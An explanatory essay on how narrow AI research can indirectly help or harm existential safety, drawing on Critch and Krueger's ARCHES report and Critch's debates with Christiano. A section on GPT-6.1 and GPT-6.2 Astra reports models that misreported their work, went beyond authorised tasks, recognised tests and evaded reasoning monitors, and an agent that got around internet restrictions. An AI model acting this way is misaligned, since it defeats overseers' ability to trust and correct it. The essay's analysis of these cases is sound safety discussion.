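# Flow-through effects: how progress on narrow AI research directions can benefit or harm existential safety

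## What flow-through effects are and how human-AI arrangements are classified

A flow-through effect is an indirect effect, in which A changes C by changing B. The idea matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers mostly work on narrow problems, often involving one system and one user, while human extinction, the outcome some of them fear most, would arise in a world of many users and many systems. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Better transparency methods, which are used to inspect how a single AI system works inside, can help a person understand individual systems well enough to direct many at once, including systems that pass work on to other systems. That in turn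 can help groups of people keep control over large numbers of machines when instructions go wrong.

The same chain can end badly. Institutions that understand each of their own systems can hand them more work, faster, and so can their rivals. Critch described a race between powerful institutions, each relying on many systems that it understands individually, while nobody understands how all the systems interact globally. People then suffer pollution or some other harm as a side effect. The same transparency research can lead to either outcome, depending on how institutions use it and whether anyone has worked out the interactions by then. Critch offered this as an illustration and put no odds on either ending. The interview was about *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report he had just finished with David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal.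 Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research might be steered away from human extinction, and most of the vocabulary for describing such chains comes from them.

### An older use of the phrase, in charity

The phrase was used earlier in philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in May 2013 in *Flow-through effects*, a post on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. He argued that economic development tends to do good in unplanned ways. The people a charity helps go on to help others, so the indirect benefits of a gift might be much larger than the direct one. He thought it was even conceivable that paying for malaria nets was the best way to advance women's education. As evidence, he cited the rise in quality of life on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution and the decline of some feared harms of technology. For example, US emissions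 of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, spiked in the mid-twentieth century and later fell.

Nick Beckstead, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected in the comments that a problem ten times larger should also have indirect effects about ten times larger, so counting them need not change which problem comes first. Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor has a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, Y is better, with 1,000 expected lives against 100. But if each person saved has a 1% chance of taking up the remaining problem, with the donor's own odds of success, then solving X produces ten new attempts on Y. Together these have roughly a 1% chance of solving Y, which is worth another 10,000 lives. Karnofsky concluded that X is now better by a factor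 of about ten, but his numbers don't support this, because the donor has only a 10% chance of solving X in the first place. Working on X is therefore worth 10% of 11,000 lives, or 1,100, against 1,000 for Y. That is close to a tie, though the indirect effect of working on X is still ten times the direct one. Beckstead first called the example an edge case, then allowed that it might apply where success is all-or-nothing and changes the world, a description that fits preventing extinction fairly well.

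Both men were arguing about the size of indirect effects, and they took those effects to be good on the whole. Critch's chain casts doubt on whether they are, and without knowing that, we can't use their size to decide whether to do more or less of the work.

Karnofsky acknowledged that global catastrophic risks were one of the most compelling cases for harm from technology, but answered that faster development seemed safer than slower "from here". This gives little support for applying his presumption to AI research. People had time to notice the damage from acid rain and regulate, but extinction would leave no one to do either. Two centuries of improvement provide little evidence about the risk of extinction because, as Critch remarked in the Future of Life Institute interview, nobody would be having the conversation if it had ever happened. A record of general growth also provides little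 evidence about one technology that might itself be the source of the danger.

Others had doubts by August 2013, when Karnofsky discussed the subject by telephone with Beckstead, Paul Christiano and two others. In the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), Christiano said that people understood very little about the long-run effects of economic growth or faster technological progress. Karnofsky agreed that the question was important but doubted that studying it would yield much beyond guesswork. By 2021 he was more guarded about the presumption itself. In Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, he compared general progress to rowing a ship faster towards wherever it is already going. He still expected rowing to do good by default over the next few decades, but he did not think the record was good enough to assume that it always would, and he worried about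 a dramatic acceleration.

### Existential safety, safety and alignment

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI technology from posing risks that are morally as bad as human extinction, or worse. ARCHES defines it more narrowly, as only the survival of the human species. Critch used the narrower definition because people can agree more easily on whether humans still exist than on which other outcomes would be equally bad.

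AI safety is the wider term and covers any effort to stop AI systems from doing harm. People worried about extinction had so long used the term as a polite name for that concern that, by 2020, Critch had repeatedly heard that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety. Such navigation is part of AI safety, since a car that learned to drive on dry roads is safer if it recognises rain as unfamiliar and pulls over. But Critch thought an extra idea in this area would do nothing in particular for humanity's survival, because companies such as Uber and Google would never neglect it. He accepted that some solutions for present-day systems would carry over to existential safety. Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create false confidence.

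Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what a given person or institution wants. (Some writers also require the system to succeed. Critch calls the first version intent alignment and the second impact alignment.) Alignment differs from existential safety, as an analogy with pollution shows. Alice drives to work because the trip benefits her and her share of the air pollution is tiny. Everyone else reasons the same way, and they all end up with polluted air that none of them wanted. Similarly, if many AI systems each faithfully serve their owners, every system is aligned, but together they may still make the Earth harder to live on.

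This disagreement is partly about terminology. Lucas Perry, who conducted the interview, said that leaving such harms unsolved also sounds like a failure of alignment. Critch agreed that it would be, if alignment meant that AI as a whole serves humanity as a whole. But he said that people who write out the alignment problem almost always write down one human's goals and one machine's goals, and that the broader meaning invites a long debate over whose values count. Almost everyone can oppose extinction without settling that debate. The narrower meaning of alignment is more useful for tracing flow-through effects because it makes the step from one user to many explicit.

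### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe dealings between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task or responsibility to one or more AI systems. The term implies that humans remain responsible, and it still makes sense when several people want different things. Their labels give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. Critch began using the labels in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, after noticing that his students kept switching between cases without saying which one they meant.

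- Single/single delegation has one person and one AI system. Somebody relies on Gmail to send messages.
- Single/multi delegation has one person and several systems. A shopkeeper might use one program to order stock, another to set prices and another to answer customers.
- Multi/single delegation has several people or organisations and one system. Critch imagined OpenAI selling Microsoft a service that summarises 10,000 customer emails a day, so that the customers and both companies all depend on the same system.
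- Multi/multi delegation has several of each. Uber's and Waymo's driverless cars change lanes around one another, and each fleet answers to a different company.

Both numbers depend on what one counts as a single stakeholder or a single system. A "single" stakeholder can be a whole company or government if it is organised well enough to act as one, and Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. They also define an AI system broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, so one could treat all the driverless cars in a city as thousands of systems or as one. The shopkeeper's programs could also count as a single system with three parts. Classifying an arrangement requires choosing how to count, and some problems are invisible until somebody makes that choice. In the email case, the customers are responsible for what they ask, Microsoft for what it provides, and OpenAI for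 telling Microsoft what the customers want, but nobody is responsible for the whole. That gap would hardly show if the case were counted as one person and one system.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Delegating well takes three human abilities, which Critch and Krueger introduce through a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. The first is comprehension. Alice needs a basic understanding of how Bob works and what he can do, and someone delegating to an AI system needs to understand how it works and what it will do. The second is instruction, which means explaining her wishes in a way Bob will understand. The third is control, the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. Even a willing Bob may misread Alice badly, so she needs ways to limit the damage. She can revoke his access to the building or the computers, or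 fire him, after which the other employees will mostly stop going along with his plans.

Comprehension can be pictured as information flowing from Bob to Alice, and instruction as information flowing from Alice to Bob. Control is for when communication has broken down, as when a Gmail user closes an account that has started sending spam. Critch and Krueger treat control as a special case because it overrides whatever anyone typed or said, though pulling a plug could also be described as an instruction that the laws of physics carry out. Control is not always available, since the internet, for example, has no owner who could switch it off.

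The comparison with Bob makes it seem that we understand machines better than we do. Alice can guess what Bob will do by imagining herself in his place, because human minds have a lot in common, but this method fails with AI. Critch and Krueger cite an experiment in which researchers made a toy turtle that any person would recognise but that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. A user who predicted the classifier's behaviour by asking what she herself would see would be wrong without knowing it.

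Adding people makes each ability harder to define. In the interview, Critch asked whether a group understands a system once every member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive meeting about it, but he did not answer the question. He and Krueger arrange research areas in a lattice that pairs the abilities with the kinds of delegation. In these terms, Critch's opening example is that progress in single/single comprehension contributes to single/multi instruction, which then helps or harms multi/multi control.

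### What ARCHES set out to do

Critch and Krueger considered how 29 directions of AI research might each affect human survival. Their central concern is prepotent AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse even if everyone agreed to try. Very fast self-replication or great skill at manipulating people might be enough to make an AI prepotent, even if it is not superintelligent (far more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field).

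A research direction qualified for the list if it could be used in some way for existential safety, and many of the 29 would attract researchers for other reasons. Critch and Krueger kept directions with dangerous uses because they expected that dropping them would leave "a very empty document". They discuss the possible side effects of each direction separately, as things to avoid rather than as forecasts. Computer scientists seldom discussed such effects in their papers at the time. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should require a discussion of negative impacts. Hecht's group compared their field's habits to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

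The side effects they list for single/single research in general illustrate the method. Competing developers who trust their systems more may be more willing to release them, which makes a race worse. Releasing the systems before anyone understands how they will interact is a further danger. Consumers who rely on AI for most mental and physical tasks may lose the ability to do them. Turning a system off is a good solution for a simple machine, but it is politically hopeless once people depend on the system to distribute food.

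In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger did not rank the research directions or try to show that extinction from AI is likely. Critch described the result as "a view rather than a plan", since a plan would also have to consider which areas other people neglect and which ones industry will solve unprompted. When he scored ten research areas in November 2020, he spoke only for himself and called the scores entirely subjective. So a researcher choosing between transparency and, say, lane-change agreements for rival car fleets can learn from ARCHES how either might help or hurt, but not which to pick. Critch did not want the uncertainty to stop anyone from working. He had met researchers who avoided a topic because it might speed up AI, and he mostly saw them lose productivity.

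## How early deployment can turn research progress into harm

A result can help every researcher who reads it and still do damage once a company builds it into a product. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish research benefits, which go to people working on later problems, from deployment benefits, which depend on what happens when somebody uses the result. They think it reasonable to expect that findings about one user and one system will help researchers who study many users and many systems. They also describe how deploying those findings can do harm.

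Suppose researchers make a major breakthrough in single/single delegation, so that one person can get one powerful AI system to do what she wants, but nobody yet understands multi/multi delegation well. Companies then release several of these systems, each serving a different customer, which creates a multi/multi arrangement. The engineers designed each system around its own user, so they have not accounted for how all the users and systems will affect one another. Critch and Krueger expect many errors to result, including safety problems if the systems together have enough influence.

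In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A releases a powerful system that manages an online service for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent AI, and careful reviewers could have approved either project on its own. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that each emit carbon in their own economic interest, and warn that "AI pollution" could build up in a similar way. The example assumes a system that can upgrade itself with other people's code, but the general argument requires only that systems affect one another in ways their designers never tested.

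Widespread use also makes small failure rates matter more. Critch considered a million occasions on which people hand tasks to AI systems, a number he called modest given the world's population. To be just 55% sure that none of them leads to disaster, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one on average. A company that tests its assistant on a few thousand tasks learns almost nothing about failures that rare. An error rate of 1%, which many customers would accept in an email assistant, means 10,000 errors in a million uses, though people can notice and fix most errors of that kind.

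Society usually copes with a technology that arrives too early by making mistakes and correcting them. Critch and Krueger accept this, but nobody could learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. The argument that early deployment threatens existential safety therefore requires that interactions between systems could produce a fatal error before smaller errors have taught people how to prevent it. Critch and Krueger cite conflicting research on how often complicated systems fail badly. Work on tightly coupled complex systems suggests that people should expect catastrophic failures by default, while studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that good management can keep hazardous systems running for decades without incident. The second finding is only partly reassuring, because prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely.

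Critch and Krueger also make this harm conditional on multi/multi research failing to keep pace. The time available for that research depends on how quickly one powerful system turns into many.

### How one system becomes many

Critch and Krueger expect this to happen quickly. Under what they call the multiplicity thesis, soon after somebody works out how one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to gain a share of control over it, or to reproduce what it can do. They give four routes:

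- Outsiders try to own the system or share control of it, because it can affect so much.
- The creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have settled the matter, perhaps because they doubted they would succeed, and the higher stakes split a team that used to act as one.
- The creators copy the system and sell it to outside buyers.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

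Recent releases fit the thesis fairly well. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and made it available the same day in ChatGPT Work and Codex and to outside developers, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offered businesses and developers lower costs as well as better results. Competitors are close behind or ahead, depending on the test. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also said the company had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers.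 This precaution suggests that others want to copy the model.

Outsiders have also sought to profit from these systems and to influence them. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks. Disputes among a system's creators are harder to observe from outside.

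For commercial models, then, "soon" can mean the day of release. Commercial releases are weaker evidence about a system near prepotence, whose owner might gain more by using it privately than by selling access. So far, owners have not kept models that help build other models to themselves. OpenAI sold access to GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was the first model the company had released externally that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement. Still, the multiplicity thesis is a claim about incentives. Laws, secrecy or a company's own decision can keep a system from spreading despite those incentives.

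Some people accept that others will copy the first powerful AI system, and conclude that it should be strong enough to prevent anyone else from making one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch called this reasoning logically valid but politically and socially crazy. He would not worry about ten laboratories looking for principles that all AI technology could follow, but if all ten had plans to take over the world safely, he would worry that one of them would wrongly believe it had worked out how.

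### Side effects of serving one user well

Premature release is one of four side effects that Critch and Krueger attach to single/single solutions in general.

- Racing: greater trust in their systems can hurry competing developers into release. Haste also makes it harder to guard against theft or accidental release, and a military group that was losing the race might use its technology in a desperate attack on its rivals.
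- Enfeeblement: a generation that had lost its skills to machines could mismanage the hazardous technologies it had inherited, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and other abilities so that people would notice a decline.
- Misleading safety precedents: an off switch works well until the machine can plan ways to stop anyone from using it.
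- Premature proliferation: individually useful systems spread before anyone has studied how they interact.

Finishing multi/multi research in time would address only some of these problems. It would help most with premature proliferation, and it might ease racing if it produced agreements that rivals could trust. But people could lose their skills even if all their AI systems worked together perfectly, and a misleading precedent could cause a disaster even with only one developer and one system. Multi/multi research keeping pace is therefore not enough to make single/single progress safe in general, though it is enough when the harm comes from interactions.

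The racing argument also depends on what developers learn, because a better way of understanding a system can give its developer the confidence to release it or expose a fault that delays the release. Critch and Krueger list racing as a possibility but do not estimate how often either outcome would happen.

### Whether people would coordinate in time

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that people might manage many powerful systems with treaties, standards and laws, without any new technical theory of how the systems interact. Their main evidence for this view is the Montreal Protocol. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the protocol banning their production only 14 years later, in 1987. Critch and Krueger also point to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with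 no formal hierarchy that created and governs TCP/IP, the shared rules that computers use to exchange data.

On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical solutions beforehand. Critch and Krueger give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' use of automated trading systems. They expect larger and less predictable effects if AI lets algorithms interact in more areas of life. They also cite the First World War, in which military leaders had machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them, and casualties were unprecedented.

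A thought experiment extends the worry to useful technology. In it, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster ten years from now. Science and diplomacy might flourish. But even without anyone wanting to do damage, polluting industries could quickly wreck the environment if they sped up the most, and rapid political change could lead more groups to try to seize power by force.

The historical cases differ mainly in how fast the harm arrived. Ozone loss was slow enough for scientists to measure it and for governments to negotiate a treaty, whereas the flash crash was too fast for negotiation. But markets recovered, so the crash was also an error that people could survive and learn from. We have no historical case of people coping with a fast error that they could not undo, so history can't settle the disagreement.

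Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right. They think pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear. They instead offer a value judgement called multi/multi preparedness, that people would be wise to study the challenges of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. An optimist can accept this if the effort of early study is small compared with the harm of being unprepared. Accepting it doesn't require anyone to stop working on single/single delegation.

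One objection is that nobody can design good rules for groups of systems without first understanding the individual systems. Critch compared this to learning about clay before building a house out of it. He called the position reasonable but doubted there would be enough time to work in that order. Companies can't sell a powerful system that they can't get to do what anyone wants, so he expected them to release the technology as soon as powerful alignment methods arrived. Alignment researchers had long warned that AI capabilities would arrive before anyone knew how to align them, and Critch was similarly warning that alignment methods would arrive before anyone knew how to handle the problems that come after alignment.

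In his 2020 post, he gave another reason for starting early. A company can more easily dismiss a proposed rule as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away than if they are one year away. Computer scientists can therefore make future rules more credible by starting to publish honest solutions now. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that better institutions were among the most important things to work on. But he thought the obvious steps were to improve those institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society, and he did not think computer scientists were the best people for that work.

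### What better reliability does to a release date

The same exchange included a sharper disagreement about what companies do when their systems become more reliable. The disagreement was over research on out-of-distribution robustness, which aims to keep a system working when conditions differ from those in its training. Critch had scored it 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, partly because he thought companies would mostly use progress to release more AI sooner.

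Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Better research would then have little or no effect on how reliable released systems are. Critch confirmed that this was more or less his assumption. He thought reliability was so dominant in real release decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct, and he expected progress mostly to move release "a bit earlier in time".

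As a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes errors on 10% of tasks, research halves the error rate every year, and companies release the system when errors fall to 1%. The error rate after *t* years is 10% × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>, which reaches 1% after log<sub>2</sub>10, or about 3.3, years. If the pace doubles and errors halve every six months, companies release the system after about 1.7 years. Suppose also that research on how groups of users and systems interact takes three years in either case. It then finishes about four months before release at the original pace but 1.3 years after release at the doubled pace, even though the released system has the same 1% error rate.

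Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities. In his example, a company releases a system when its combined reliability and speed reach some threshold. If the threshold is six points and each quality gains one point a year, the system comes out in year 3 with three points for each. If reliability improves twice as fast, the system comes out in year 2 with four points for reliability and two for speed. The released system is slower but more reliable, which Christiano would count as good if reliability helps developers give their systems socially desirable properties.

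The release date also moves in Christiano's version, to a year earlier in this example. If group-level research still needs three years, it would have finished on time for the original release but is now a year late. So in both models, faster reliability research can reduce the time for preparation. The models differ on whether society gets a more reliable system in return.

We can treat Critch's view as an extreme case of Christiano's. Suppose companies give a point of reliability nine times the weight of a point of speed and require a total of 30. At the original pace, they again release in year 3 with three points for reliability, since 9 × 3 + 3 = 30. If progress on reliability is twice as fast, they release after about 1.6 years with only 3.2 points for reliability. More of the progress on reliability goes into an earlier release when companies weigh reliability more heavily.

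| Release rule | Pace of reliability research | Release after | Reliability at release | Margin if group-level research takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar | Original | 3.3 years | 1% errors | +0.3 years |
| Fixed bar | Doubled | 1.7 years | 1% errors | −1.3 years |
| Sum, equal weights | Original | 3 years | 3 points | 0 |
| Sum, equal weights | Doubled | 2 years | 4 points | −1 year |
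| Sum, reliability counts nine times | Original | 3 years | 3 points | 0 |
| Sum, reliability counts nine times | Doubled | 1.6 years | 3.2 points | −1.4 years |

These numbers assume that group-level research takes three years regardless of progress in other fields. But findings about single systems should speed it up, which is the research benefit that Critch and Krueger expect. Under the fixed bar, faster progress on reliability would have to cut the three years by about 45% to avoid a shortfall. That is a large spillover, though not an absurd one if group-level researchers were waiting for exactly those findings. Three years may also be optimistic, since the Montreal Protocol took 14 years from discovery to signature.

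The fixed bar also looks better for reliability if we compare systems on the same date instead of on their release days. After 3.3 years, the slower programme has just reached 1% errors, while the faster one has reached 0.1%. If companies keep updating the systems they have sold, users then are better off with the faster programme. The downside comes earlier, during the 1.6 years when the world has systems that the slower programme would not yet have released.

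Another problem with the fixed bar is that companies can apply it only to what they can measure. Christiano described the aim of robustness research as testing whether a system will keep some property after deployment when developers can check for it only during training. Better tests could reveal hidden faults, so that a system with the same apparent 1% error rate would be safer. Progress on reliability could also raise the bar if, as Critch himself argues, showing that a standard is achievable makes governments more likely to demand it. He could reply that customers already demand reliability, so researchers add little by showing that it is possible.

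Critch did not want researchers to avoid robustness for this reason. He claimed more generally that alignment progress speeds up the release of powerful AI and so leaves less time to establish international treaties. Christiano answered that developers who can better control what their systems try to do are less likely to build highly competent systems that pursue things nobody wants. This benefit shrinks if developers would not have released uncontrolled systems anyway, so it depends on how they decide whether to release a system.

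Data on many releases could help distinguish the models. If companies launch a system once its reliability reaches a fixed bar, successive systems should be about equally reliable at launch, and a breakthrough in reliability should lead to an earlier launch. If companies launch once the sum of a system's qualities is high enough, a breakthrough should also make systems more reliable at launch, and companies should sometimes accept worse reliability in exchange for large gains elsewhere. The most informative case would be a reliability method that only some companies had, because researchers could compare those companies' launch dates and systems with everyone else's. Researchers would need to run the same tests on every system and keep the tests hard enough to reveal failures.

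### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

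GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "laziness", a tendency to give up or cut corners on difficult tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce this, and customers would value the improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Neither release model includes this trade-off, since in both, reliability can improve without making anything else worse.

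Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off" in safety and alignment, which sounds like Christiano's account, and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like Critch's. The decision to postpone the release fits both accounts. A company with a fixed bar would reject a model that fell below it, and a company that weighed several qualities would reject the same model if it lost more in honesty and restraint than it gained in persistence. The decision does show that a leading developer can postpone a commercial release and give alignment failures as the reason, and that testing can slow a release that a confident developer might have rushed.

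OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's lawsuit was pending. Training of OpenAI's most advanced models was on hold after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, in an incident that did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day, which added commercial pressure in the other direction. Asianet Newsable reported these circumstances but did not establish how much any of them affected the decision. A company might apply a stricter standard in such a week than in a quiet one.

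OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade than under the original October plan. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. That safety measure allowed the company to resume training, much as Critch would expect.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new models, on launch day. In highlights quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, on most alignment evaluations. According to Rojas, OpenAI also claims a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A fixed bar would lead one to expect this combination of roughly constant alignment and better, cheaper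 work.

But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had cited how GPT-6.1 Astra communicated about its work as one of the two faults behind the decision to shelve it. OpenAI therefore can't have required every form of honesty to stay at least as good as in GPT-6 Astra. It may have set a lower minimum that only GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, or accepted more omissions in return for other improvements. Scores for all three versions on the same tests would help to show which explanation is right.

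The scores may have become less trustworthy. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argued that similar scores now mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenges grow. If that is right, GPT-6.2 Astra could have met the same measured standard while actually being less reliable. Critch's and Christiano's models both leave out this possibility.

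These decisions mostly concern how one company's model behaves towards the people using it. OpenAI has also begun testing for some interactions between agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between them, including engagement with messages from external agents. Such tests address a small part of multi/multi delegation before release, at one company and for one model at a time.

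## Whether AIs that each serve their own user are safe together

The timing of releases matters for existential safety only if some danger remains once every AI system reliably does what its own user wants. In the comments on his 2020 post, Critch argued with Paul Christiano about how much danger would remain. Both thought aligned AI would leave the world with many important problems. Christiano asked which of these problems, if any, needed new technical research on groups of people and AI systems.

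### Using the institutions we have

People already have ways of dealing with many parties who want different things, and Christiano expected these to carry over by default. An organisation can use the same alignment methods as an individual, so a company or a ministry could have AI systems that pursue its goals while it still sets those goals through its existing rules. AI systems could also take part in markets and democracies, each on behalf of one person.

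Christiano added that aligned systems might help people negotiate or draft agreements. Two governments that distrust each other could each have an AI search for terms both would accept and check the draft for loopholes. He raised this because Critch had described using alignment directly to make the world safer as, in effect, a plan to take over the world. Christiano also opposed such plans, but he didn't think helping with a treaty was one.

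Critch worried that a world full of aligned systems would become too complicated for people to follow, and that they would then be unable to hold the international economy accountable for their wellbeing. Christiano answered that AI systems could understand society and intervene in it on people's behalf. If a citizen can't follow the dealings of ten thousand automated firms, her own AI could follow them and explain what matters to her. Making it do that well is a single/single problem. Critch also expected events to move too fast for humans to monitor, so that algorithms would have to govern other algorithms. Christiano compared this to saying that the legal system might no longer cope if everyone were smarter. He thought the natural remedy was to improve the legal system as the demands on it grew.

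Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought this view was premature, because experiments with learning agents might show that AI systems tend to coordinate in some damaging way that a particular regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that it was too early to say whether AI needs different rules from those that good government needs anyway.

### Systems that fit into a society

Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier or better able to survive. It might only speed the society towards a destructive outcome. If both sides in a lawsuit hire better lawyers, each client gets better service, but the case may last longer and cost more.

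He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society as well as serving someone in it. Such a system needs a transparent structure in addition to a good objective, so that outsiders can see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours, which adds political instability and competitive pressure. Suppose a government runs a military planning system that is perfectly loyal to it but completely opaque. A rival government can't tell whether the plans are defensive, even if it knows that the system is loyal.

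A sufficiently well-aligned system might realize that its user would benefit if others could trust it, and redesign itself to be more trustworthy. Critch preferred not to rely on this. He thought developers had to build in the right structure from the start to bring existential risk below about 3% or 1%. He also put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than misalignment between individual systems and their users or creators. He did not derive these estimates from a model.

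A society's demands can be bad, which is a difficulty for Critch's view. Daniel Filan pointed out in the same thread that established companies sometimes capture their regulators, who then treat them leniently and new competitors harshly. An AI system that fits into such an arrangement helps preserve it. Filan still thought existential safety would probably benefit if more people could make demands of AI companies, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's technology is.

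The two positions overlap more than they appear to in the exchange. An AI negotiator that the other side can't trust will get worse deals, so users have some reason to want the transparency that Critch recommends. This incentive is strongest in repeated, open dealings such as trade. It is much weaker where secrecy gives an advantage, as in military planning, because transparency puts the owner at a disadvantage while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Critch's argument for separate research is therefore strongest in those cases.

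### A million operations

Even systems that nearly always serve their users could be dangerous in large numbers. Critch's figure of about 99.99994% certainty in each operation, for 55% confidence that a million of them cause no disaster, follows if failures are independent. If *p* is the chance that one operation is safe, then

*p*<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 0.55, so *p* = 0.55<sup>1/1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.9999994.

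That allows about six failures in ten million. At one failure in a million, the chance of getting through all the operations safely falls to 37%. At one in ten thousand, it is practically zero, since the expected number of disasters is about a hundred.

Failures of AI systems may not be independent, because many systems share a design. In an extreme case, all million operations use one model, which has a 45% chance of containing a flaw that causes disaster on first use and otherwise never fails. The chance that all the operations are safe is still 55%, but one successful use would show that the other 999,999 are safe too. If failures were instead independent and occurred at Critch's rate, a thousand trials would all go well 99.94% of the time, so people would learn very little from a clean record. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases, and the conditions they work in keep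 changing, so a thousand safe uses in a controlled setting may not predict the next million.

This calculation is a reason not to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, and Critch later used it to argue this against Christiano. It doesn't show that alignment is insufficient, because one could reasonably conclude from it that researchers should make individual systems far more reliable.

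Critch's version for harms that accumulate supports his case better. If society can tolerate 100 units of pollution or resource loss from a million operations, each operation can cause at most 0.0001 units on average. Critch's post gives 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary. Every operation could do exactly what its user wanted and still exceed the limit.

### Production that continues whoever runs it

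In 2021 Critch followed up with stories of how a world of many AI systems could end in extinction. In one of them, companies adopt AI management software, and the most automated firms respond faster and make better deals. These firms begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until they can operate as a group without input from anyone else. Firms that slow down to consider human welfare lose business to firms that don't. Replacing any one firm's managers, owners or software would not help, because competition would push the replacements in the same direction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it persists regardless of which agents carry it out. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but the machines do not.

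Christiano objected that the AI systems in this story are plainly misaligned. A firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade and invest efficiently, but it would then use the proceeds for their benefit. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the danger to the board. Christiano also thought that preserving what humans value would reduce efficiency very little, so competition need not eliminate firms that did so.

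Critch said that the boards would have given up such conversations with their automated executives. At first, the executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to skip them. It warns them that its decisions will drift from their wishes, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped skipping the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a bargaining failure, and he would have the next talented researcher work on bargaining.

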